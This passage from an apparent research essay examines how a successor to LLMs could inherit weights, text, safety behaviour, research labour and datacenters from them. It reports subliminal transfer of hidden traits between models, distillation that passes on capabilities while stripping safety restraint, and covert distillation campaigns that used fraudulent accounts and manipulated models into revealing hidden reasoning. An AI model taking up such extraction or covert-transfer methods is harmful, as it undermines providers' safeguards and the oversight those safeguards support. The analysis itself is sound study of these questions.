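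Weak teachers can also make a student worse. When Lu and Liu trained an 8-billion-weight student with each of the three smaller teachers, it became 0.6% to 3.2% worse at predicting text like its training data, but improved by 1.4% to 4.8% on other kinds of text.

A different set of experiments gives the student only the weak teacher's answers for the task, with no correct ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, introduced the method as a way to study how people might supervise AI that is more capable than they are. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the three steps. Researchers first train a small pretrained model on correct answers, then train a large pretrained model on the small one's answers. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered is

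$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{best case} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best case 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the best case. In the original experiments, a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

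The student can do better than its teacher because it already knows much of what the task requires, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to perform. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with students from different points in pretraining. They trained 154 saved versions of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and 317 of an OLMo model with 7 billion to judge which of two replies was more helpful or harmless, using answers from a teacher with 1 billion weights. The first 15 or so Pythia versions did not surpass the teacher. Later versions did, and their scores then levelled off.

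This experiment may overstate how essential pretraining is. The team froze the student's network and trained only a simple output layer, so the student had no way to learn useful features from the weak answers. In theoretical models, a student without pretraining can pass its teacher if it has some other advantage, such as more capacity or a rule that stops training before the student has copied all the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) showed that in one such model the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. However, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that a student trained for too long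 will learn the teacher's mistakes.

A successor could therefore learn from LLMs without being permanently limited to their level, as long as it has another source of knowledge and its developers reduce the teacher's influence in time. These experiments do not show how a system without another source could get far beyond its teacher.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

Text written by an LLM is easier to store and share than the model's full output probabilities, and a student model can train on it even with a different tokenizer or none. The concern is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data.

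The basic mechanism is sampling. Suppose that a phrase appears in 1 in 10,000 of the sentences people write, and that a model with exactly the right probabilities writes 10,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

A second model trained only on those sentences would never see the phrase, and neither would any model trained on the second one's output.

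Real models can also favour likely text systematically, particularly when developers tell them to pick the most probable tokens. Let $p$ be the phrase's frequency in human writing and $p_g$ its frequency in the output of generation $g$. If each training set contains a share $r$ of human text, and each model reproduces the phrase at a fraction $b$ of the rate at which it saw it, then on average

$$p_{g+1} = b\,\big(r\,p + (1-r)\,p_g\big)$$

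With $b = 0.9$ and no human text, the phrase falls to 35% of its original frequency after ten generations and keeps falling towards zero. If half of every training set is human text, it settles at 82% of its original frequency. In this simple model, collapse requires a long chain of models and little or no fresh human data.

A paradigm change would probably involve a much shorter chain. The successor's builders would train it on text from existing LLMs, perhaps just once, and they would still have the human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studies this single-round case. It mixes ordinary web text with one of two kinds of synthetic data, web pages that a model has rephrased or "textbooks" that a model has generated, and compares the mixtures at several scales. The content of a rephrased page still comes from its human author, whereas the model supplies the content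 of a textbook. Rephrasing should therefore preserve more rare facts, as long as the model does not remove or distort them.

Apple's experiments show that even a single round of training on a teacher's outputs can narrow what a student learns. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's most likely token, the students became overconfident about real text, and longer training made this worse. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated and improved with more training. Text sampled at random from an LLM should cause less damage than text made only of its top choices, because less likely tokens still appear sometimes.

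Training on a model's output is not harmful in itself. In one of Lu and Liu's comparisons, the teacher and student had the same size and amount of training and differed only in their random seed, yet the student scored 1.5% higher on the 15 tests than it did without the teacher. However, the conditions for collapse were absent, because the student had the teacher's full probabilities and real text, and there was only one round.

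A distant successor is probably more at risk of gaps in its knowledge than of complete collapse. Human text could fill those gaps, and so could the successor's own experience if it learned by acting or observing. A builder who relied on LLM text alone would pass on the LLM's blind spots.

### Hidden traits

Students can also pick up habits that the training data does not mention. In a 2025 experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was more likely to answer "cat". They called this subliminal learning. It did not appear when teacher and student had different random starting weights. Their explanation was that two networks with the same starting weights represent things in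 the same way, so a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to change its other behaviour in the same direction.

Later work found the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a common method that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex it can be. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training, and in 1% after training at rank 1, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. At rank 32, removing the instruction used in training reduced the figure from 50% to 13%.

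*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested a larger set of smaller models and did find transfer between different models. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The last column below covers only runs in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control did.

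| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without one. Contrary to Nief and colleagues' findings, Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of a model's weights. The teams used different models and training settings. In addition, Tang's team often got its strongest results between different Pythia models only after training had damaged the student's general language ability.

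Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage. But much of the signal was fairly easy to see. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in many contexts, and the student can learn from this even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the loss in one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost no transfer remained.

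Pythia and OLMo are both transformers with similar tokenizers, so these experiments did not test a very different kind of network. The trend suggests that number sequences would pass few of an LLM's hidden traits to a successor with a very different design. Ordinary text is a more likely route, because it can express a preference or bias in a form that any capable model could learn.

### Whether safety training passes over

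Training one model on another's outputs can transfer capabilities without reliably transferring safety training. *DART* (2026) distilled the ability to reason about when demographic groups should be treated differently. The student learned the reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper suggests that distillation may pass on skills shown in the examples but lose constraints that the examples only imply. Few of a teacher's ordinary answers require it to refuse, so a student that imitates them gets little practice in refusing.

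Distillation can even weaken safety training that the student already has. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students that learned harmless tasks from a teacher became more useful but also complied with harmful requests more often. The prompt format used for the tasks increased this harmful compliance. The researchers trained only LoRA adapters, but they expect similar damage when all the weights are trained.

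Developers can deliberately transfer safety behaviour from a teacher model to a student model. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so that it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless requests, then used it to train a student. The student learned the safety behaviour without becoming reluctant to answer harmless questions.

All three experiments transferred behaviour from one LLM to another. Transfer to a different architecture could be harder, because the method in *SafeSteer* requires the teacher to score the student's own output. Together with Chen and colleagues' warning that conversion may weaken alignment, the experiments suggest that a successor could acquire much of an LLM's ability before it had comparable safeguards. Its builders would have to teach and test those safeguards separately, and they might not have time to do so in a fast transition.

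### Students that learn in other ways

Nearly every student model described here learns by predicting text, as its teacher did. The results may therefore not apply to a system that learns mainly from rewards or from predicting what happens in the physical world.

On-policy distillation is the closest of these methods to reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues describe a version that gives the student a reward for each token $y_t$ it writes:

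$$r_t = \log p_T(y_t) - \log p_S(y_t)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are again the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The reward is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. Averaged over the student's choices, it equals minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so the student maximises it by matching the teacher. A system that learns from rewards could therefore learn from an LLM in principle, as long as the LLM can score what it does. But this reward alone gives the student no reason to go beyond its teacher. For that, developers would have to add rewards for success at the task itself.

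An LLM can easily score a student's text or code, but scoring the movements of a robot arm is much harder because training on text doesn't give the LLM probabilities for motor commands. Developers could instead ask the LLM to describe a goal, break it into steps or judge the result, and turn its answers into rewards. A student that predicts video could learn from an LLM's descriptions of each scene. In both cases, the LLM would pass on only what it can express in words, and the student would have to learn the rest from experience.

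Byrnes expects imitation to hinder a brain-like learner, and none of these results refutes that, since the student models in these experiments are built to imitate. A direct test would train the same reinforcement learner with and without help from an LLM and compare the two at several stages. If Byrnes is right, the learner with help would fall behind or stop improving earlier. If the learner with help led at first and the one without help later caught up, as in Apple's experiments, LLMs would make weak versions of the successor appear sooner without making the final system much better.

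## What developers reuse today, and who is allowed to

Companies that build alternatives to the standard transformer already reuse a lot from LLMs. The designs closest to the transformer reuse its training text and most of its components, and some designs with a different objective start with layers from a trained LLM. Projects that have little to do with language reuse much less. How much a developer can reuse also depends on who it is, because the companies with the best LLMs forbid customers from using them to build competing models and increasingly hide the most useful part of the output.

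### Hybrids in commercial use

Several companies have released hybrid models that they trained from random weights and that combine attention with layers that need less compute. Li and colleagues list Jamba, MiniMax-01, Falcon-H1 and Qwen3-Next, and the table adds two later models. Its last column gives the number of linear-attention or Mamba layers for each layer of full attention.

| Model | Developer and year | Weights | New layers per attention layer |
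|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Large | AI21 Labs, 2024 | 398 billion | 7 |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax, 2025 | 456 billion | 7 |
| Falcon-H1 | Technology Innovation Institute, 2025 | Up to 34 billion | Both kinds side by side in every layer |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, 2025 | 80 billion | 3 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI, 2025 | 48 billion | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, 2025 | 32 billion | About 4 |

Alibaba kept the three-to-one ratio in Qwen3.5, a much larger model released in early 2026, and Nvidia has also scaled up its hybrid design. All these models still predict the next token, and all keep some attention because it restores recall.

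Developers also reuse data. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion tokens sampled from the 36 trillion it had assembled for Qwen3, an ordinary transformer. Alibaba had used earlier Qwen models to produce some of that text, by extracting it from PDFs and by generating mathematics and code. Nvidia's documentation for Nemotron 3 Nano lists training material written by other companies' open models, including Qwen and DeepSeek.

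Alibaba reported that Qwen3-Next matched or beat the company's 32-billion-weight transformer on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. Much of the saving probably comes from using only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, a design choice separate from its new layers. Moonshot's comparison better isolates the effect of new layers. Moonshot trained the hybrid Kimi Linear and a full-attention model with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Kimi Linear did better.

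Training from scratch also simplifies the design. Li and colleagues note that evenly spaced attention layers work well in hybrids trained from scratch but poorly in converted ones. This is probably because a new network can learn to do retrieval wherever the attention layers are, whereas a converted network already does it in particular places.

MiniMax moved against this trend in October 2025, when it went back to full attention in every layer for its M2 model. Its engineers said their earlier hybrid had matched a transformer on standard tests but was worse, at larger scale, at reasoning that combines several facts. A company can reverse such a change in its next model without its customers having to do anything. If the successor to LLMs turns out to be such a hybrid, the shift has been under way since 2024 and has been very smooth.

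### Challengers that contain part of an LLM

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting text token by token is the wrong foundation for intelligence. VL-JEPA, which he and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, takes his alternative approach. Given an image or video and a question, the model predicts an embedding of the answer, a list of numbers that represents its meaning rather than its exact wording. "The kettle is boiling" and "steam is coming out of the kettle" have similar embeddings, so the model is not penalised much for predicting the embedding of one when the correct answer is the other.

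Most of VL-JEPA's language side still comes from LLMs. The part that makes the prediction started as the last eight layers of a small Llama model. The part that turns correct answers into embeddings during training started as EmbeddingGemma, which Google derived from its Gemma LLMs. In the team's comparison, VL-JEPA had half as many trainable weights as a model trained to predict tokens with the same vision network and data, and it did better. So a model trained on an objective that LeCun considers fundamentally different could still start from an LLM's weights.

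Developers of robot-control models reuse even more. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, built its π0 model on PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion weights that combines a vision network with a Gemma LLM. The company added about 300 million new weights that produce motor commands. It later found that training signals from these new weights damaged knowledge stored in the rest of the network, so it blocked them. Nvidia's frozen copy of a parent model protected knowledge similarly.

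Judging from these two models, a developer who needs any language ability will usually take it from an existing LLM, because training a model to learn it again would cost far more. Neither model is about to overtake LLMs in general.

### Challengers further from LLMs

Accelerated Understanding, a California company, has built the clearest example of a system with little use for an LLM. According to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), its model has no transformer and learns from physics data. It uses neural operators, networks that learn to turn one continuous quantity into another, such as today's air pressure over a region into tomorrow's. In tests it handled five trillion pieces of data in one prompt, about five million times what leading LLMs usually accept. Text would be of little use to such a system. It still needed computing hardware, which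 unnamed partners supplied, and one of the company's founders, Anima Anandkumar, had led research at Nvidia on using GPUs for advanced AI.

Pathway's approach is closer to LLMs. Its 2025 model, Dragon Hatchling, replaced the transformer with a network loosely modelled on how connections between neurons strengthen. It still learned from ordinary text and matched transformers of GPT-2's design at the same size. In the interview *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, describes written-out reasoning as something developers glue onto a transformer. Pathway wants the model to reason internally and to keep learning from experience. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes Dragon Hatchling's successor, BDH-CQ, which Pathway tested on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. By Pathway's own figures, BDH-CQ can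 cost as little as an eleventh as much to run as one of OpenAI's leading models. With 150 million weights, it is tiny by current standards, and a good score on puzzles shows little about general ability. It is unclear whether LLMs helped to produce its training material.

The start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026 after two years of secrecy. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Jev returns decisions instead of text. It can choose from named options, score something against a list of criteria or estimate the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe trains it with Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which aims to make answers given with 80% confidence correct 80% of the time. Because this method works by rewarding answers, it could train either a converted LLM or an entirely new network. TypeSafe's description of the method does not show which Jev is.

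Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, formerly of Google, founded Core Automation to build a model that keeps learning after release. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with both, reports that they do not think the next architecture has to abandon the transformer completely. Anil adds that a design that is better in theory but runs badly on real hardware has no practical value. This attitude, which Hooker's hardware lottery predicts, makes a successor that suits existing chips more likely. The founders have not specified which data or weights they will reuse.

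The same is true of LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, which is working on models that predict how the physical world behaves, and of Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project. Silver wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with Richard Sutton, gives DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof as an example. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through practice. But AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate ordinary mathematics problems into formal ones for it to practise on.

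AlphaProof supports Greenblatt's prediction that developers will mix imitation with learning from rewards. It is not evidence against Byrnes, because it is not the brain-like learner he has in mind.

These projects also inherit their founders' experience, which datasets and weights do not contain. Tworek and Anil helped build leading LLMs, and Jev's chief executive worked on ChatGPT. People like them know which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. Much of that knowledge would be useful for a quite different design, and a company cannot easily stop departing staff from taking it with them.

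### LLMs as researchers and programmers

A new architecture needs a lot of software before anyone can test it properly. Transformers run quickly partly because programmers have spent years tuning their code to the chips, and a new kind of layer may look slow only because nobody has done this work for it. LLMs are well suited to writing such code because a program can check that a new version gives the same result as the old one and measure how much faster it runs.

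METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. If the trend continued for another year, the length would grow by a factor of

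$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Preparing the software for a new kind of layer could well fit into that time. LLMs would then weaken the software half of the hardware lottery, though they would do nothing about designs that suit no existing chip.

Designing experiments is a different skill from writing code. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

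A team with a promising but immature successor would have many problems of this kind, such as deciding which of a dozen settings to test next. But it would first have to decide that an unfashionable idea was worth the effort. TasteVal's tasks began after that decision, so the result is better evidence that LLMs would speed up a successor's development than that they would find one.

Progress inside a large laboratory also depends on work that LLMs do not yet speed up. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, by the news site Decrypt, attributes this partly to the fact that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building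 its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither included a measurement of how much faster research had become.

A simple formula shows how AI can write most of the code without speeding up a project much. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

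Suppose AI makes coding and analysis ten times faster. If they take half of a project's time, perhaps because the other half is spent waiting for large training runs, the project speeds up only 1.8 times. If they take 90% of the time, as they might for a method that trains in hours on a few chips, the project speeds up 5.3 times. LLM labour would therefore be most valuable for a successor that needs little compute, which is the kind Byrnes expects.

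### What customers may not do

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, a restriction the company calls standard across the industry. A physics model or a robot controller might not count as a competitor, but a general-purpose successor to LLMs surely would.

In June 2026 Anthropic began to build part of this rule into the model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card (the safety documentation) for Claude Fable 5. The card describes safeguards that made the model less effective at developing leading LLMs, covering requests about pretraining pipelines, software for training across many machines and the design of AI chips. Anthropic would apply these safeguards without telling users, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

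Anthropic made the safeguards visible after researchers protested (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The company would openly send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also cited national security as a reason for keeping the restriction, since it does not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up in chips and the software that runs on them.

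Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. The laboratory with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else could. His concern was how to slow down AI that improves itself, but the choice of rule would also affect who gets help developing a new paradigm. Under Anthropic's rule, a leading laboratory can use its strongest model to develop a successor, while outsiders get less help with that work. The safeguards are aimed at LLMs, but they might also hinder an outsider training a different kind of network at scale, who would need many of the same pipelines.

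Only a tiny share of traffic is affected, and an outsider could use another model, so the precedent matters more than the immediate effect. If LLMs become the main source of research labour, control over what they may work on will matter as much as control over the text they write.

### Distillation by rivals

The restriction on training with a model's outputs is older, and companies have had trouble enforcing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, but it objects to covert distillation without permission.

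The quantities suggest what such a campaign can and cannot provide. Suppose that each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens of useful text. The total would be

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 32 \text{ billion tokens}$$

That is about 70% of the 45 billion tokens used to post-train the smaller Olmo 3 model, but only about 0.5% of those used to pretrain it. Text collected this way could teach a model a lot about reasoning, coding and tool use, the abilities Anthropic says the campaigns targeted. But it could not replace the trillions of tokens that give a new network its general knowledge.

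DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, but each exchange may have been more valuable. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A successor that learns mainly from rewards could use a language model's grades in the same way.

MiniMax's campaign shows how quickly a developer can switch to a newer model as its source of training data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer with this kind of access would soon have training data from each new best public LLM, although it would still need time to train on it.

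Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, though it has an interest in making that benefit look large. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central open question, and counts of exchanges don't measure it. The size would also matter for a new kind of model, because one that had learned from an LLM's outputs could look more advanced than its own learning method justified, and observers could easily misjudge how fast it would improve once it had no better model to copy.

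The campaigns continued after February. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes further attacks by seven laboratories in China. ThePrint reports that the laboratories included Alibaba, Xiaomi, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and that Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba's Qwen models. Some laboratories also bought records of other people's conversations with American models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks.

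Much of the contest now concerns reasoning, the long passage of intermediate steps that a leading LLM writes before it answers. Providers usually show customers only a summary of these steps, or nothing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, in July 2026, began manipulating the company's models into reproducing them. Hiding the steps reduces what a student model can learn. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in an OpenAI test on coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

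Defences improved sharply in late 2026. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a 90% to 99% reduction in the data that distillers harvest. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and attackers have adapted before. The defences also hurt honest customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

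Governments have become involved mainly because the dispute is between American and Chinese companies. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes cooperation between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and by September the American companies were warning the authorities about the distillation attacks. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that this is another reason to restrict chip exports. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. A successor developed in either country could therefore face political limits on what it inherits from the other country's models.

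Developers also face legal limits on using human-made text. Fortune (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own settlement with authors, who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Future developers can still buy and scan books, but they can't count on getting them for free as early LLM developers often did.

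### Open-weight models as the legal route

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download. Users can read its full output probabilities, see all its reasoning and take the network apart. Nearly every conversion experiment depended on such models. Li and colleagues, for example, started from Qwen and Llama.

Many LLM licences allow users to train other models. Alibaba released Qwen3 under a licence that permits almost any use, and DeepSeek explicitly allowed distillation from its R1 model. Meta's early Llama licences forbade using outputs to improve other LLMs. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama".

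An outsider could lawfully generate as much text with an open model as the three laboratories allegedly took from Claude for around $9,000. At the rate devrandom assumed for a Llama 3 model, 2,000 tokens a second on each chip, generating those 32 billion tokens would take about 4,400 chip-hours, priced here at $2 each. However, the outsider would be limited to open models as teachers, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by some months.

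Thomson Reuters, the information company, argues in a technical report that many institutions could reach frontier performance by giving open-weight models extensive further training. It contrasts this with lighter adaptation, such as attaching tools to a model without changing its weights. The report is about improving LLMs rather than developing a new paradigm, but a team that converted an open model to a new design could also give it extensive further training.

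This route depends on developers continuing to release good open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. If Anthropic is right that distillation helped Chinese laboratories keep pace, then some capabilities of closed American models have already reached everyone else through Chinese open models. Better defences against distillation would then also slow improvement in the open models that developers of a successor could legally use.

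Training on outputs from a rival's model is a shortcut that developers can do without, at least if they have Microsoft's money. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion weights, from scratch and without distillation from third-party models. It scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. According to a description relayed by AI Engineer (2026), the recipe excluded all text by other LLMs, even filtering it out of web pages.

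### Who could inherit most

The companies that own the leading LLMs could inherit more than anyone else. The table compares what they can use with what customers of a closed model and people who download an open model can use.

| Asset | Owner of a leading LLM | Customer of a closed model | User of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Yes, including unreleased models | No | Yes, some months behind |
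| Full output probabilities | Yes | No, or only a few | Yes |
| Complete reasoning | Yes | Usually a summary at most | Yes |
| The model's training text | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Permission to build a competitor | Yes | No | Often |
| LLM labour for AI research | Strongest models | Strong models, with some restrictions | Weaker models, without the provider's restrictions |

A laboratory that owns an LLM has the greatest advantage when the new design is a close successor to LLMs. It can convert its best unreleased model, start with abilities that nobody else can match, and introduce the new design as the next version of an existing product. An outsider can convert an open model in the same way but will start some months behind. If the new design is much better, that delay could determine who has it first.

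A distant successor would make much of that advantage irrelevant, because its builders could not use the secret weights even if they had them. They might want text from an LLM, but the experiments with weaker teachers suggest that an open model could give much of the early benefit. Outsiders can also pay for human text, published research and experienced people. The owners of the secret weights would still have stronger research agents and far more chips, which would help them most after somebody shows that the new method works. An outsider could therefore be the first to demonstrate a distant successor, but would have trouble staying ahead if the method needed a lot of compute.

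## How far chips and datacenters could be reused

A successor that could use neither an LLM's weights nor its text would still need computers, and the ones that run LLMs would probably suit it fairly well. But paying customers already use most of them, so the benefit depends heavily on who builds the successor.

### The parts of a datacenter

Engineers describe a datacenter's size by the electrical power its computers can draw, and the largest now draw more than a gigawatt (GW). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the typical cost at $44 billion per GW. Of this, $30 billion pays for computing equipment and $14 billion for the land, the building, and the electrical and cooling systems.

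Other estimates differ more on the total cost than on the share that goes to computing hardware. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that a GW of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems needs up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or 69% of the $47 billion total. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated only $35 billion per GW, with 58% going to computing hardware.

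The computing equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than the rest. To turn a purchase into a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies its price by

$$\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

where $r$ is the interest rate and $n$ the useful life in years. Its model uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the facility. At interest rates of 7% to 10%, those factors correspond to lives of five to six years and 11 to 15 years.

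| Layer | Share of construction cost | Useful life | How closely it is tied to LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Included in the next row | Land does not wear out | Not at all |
| Power and cooling equipment | About 17% | 11–15 years | Slightly |
| Building | About 15% | 11–15 years | Slightly |
| Chips and servers | About 68% | 3–6 years | Moderately: the algorithm must run in parallel |
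| Network | Included in the row above | 5–6 years | Moderately: it suits jobs spread over many chips |
| Software | Not a construction cost | Short, with frequent rewriting | Closely: much of it is tuned for attention |

The building's share comes from Analysys Mason (2026), and the chips' lifespan comes from Epoch AI. The 17% is the remainder of the $44 billion, and the last column is a judgement.

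Datacenter buildings are tied less to LLMs than to how much power each rack draws. Racks in older datacenters drew 5 to 20 kilowatts each, Analysys Mason notes, while one of Nvidia's current racks draws up to 142 kilowatts and the next generation should draw 220. A site with enough power and liquid cooling for those racks could also house less demanding machines. For its owner, Nvidia's next product is a bigger risk than a new paradigm, because it may need more power and cooling than the building can supply.

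A datacenter's grid connection is worth more than its price suggests because it takes so long to get. At the sites Epoch AI tracked, 1 to 3.6 years passed between the start of construction and the first gigawatt of power. Even if a successor to large language models needed entirely new chips, developers could skip much of that wait by installing them at an existing site.

### How much hardware exists

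Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

The total is much larger now. It roughly tripled during 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million that year, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, manufacturers would sell about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to a little over 50 million.

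The largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1.25 GW of power. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, next, with 1.02 million. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

A stock this large could make up for a poor fit between algorithm and chip. If a training run needs $C$ operations, and $N$ chips with a peak speed of $p$ spend a fraction $u$ of that speed on useful work, the run takes

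$$t = \frac{C}{N\,p\,u}$$

Greenblatt's hypothetical early successor trains on $10^{26}$ FLOP. In a similar calculation, Epoch AI uses $10^{15}$ operations per second for an H100 and 30% for $u$. With those values, Colossus 2 could finish the run in 2.6 days. If the new algorithm used the chips a tenth as efficiently, the run would take 26 days, which is still practical. At a hundredth of the efficiency, it would take about 260 days, and developers would probably have to improve the software first.

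H100-equivalents overstate the capacity some successors would get. LLM developers have learned to use very imprecise numbers, so chip designers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rough rule that halving the precision doubles the speed. By that rule, a successor that needed 32-bit numbers would get about a quarter of the stated capacity.

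### What GPUs do well and badly

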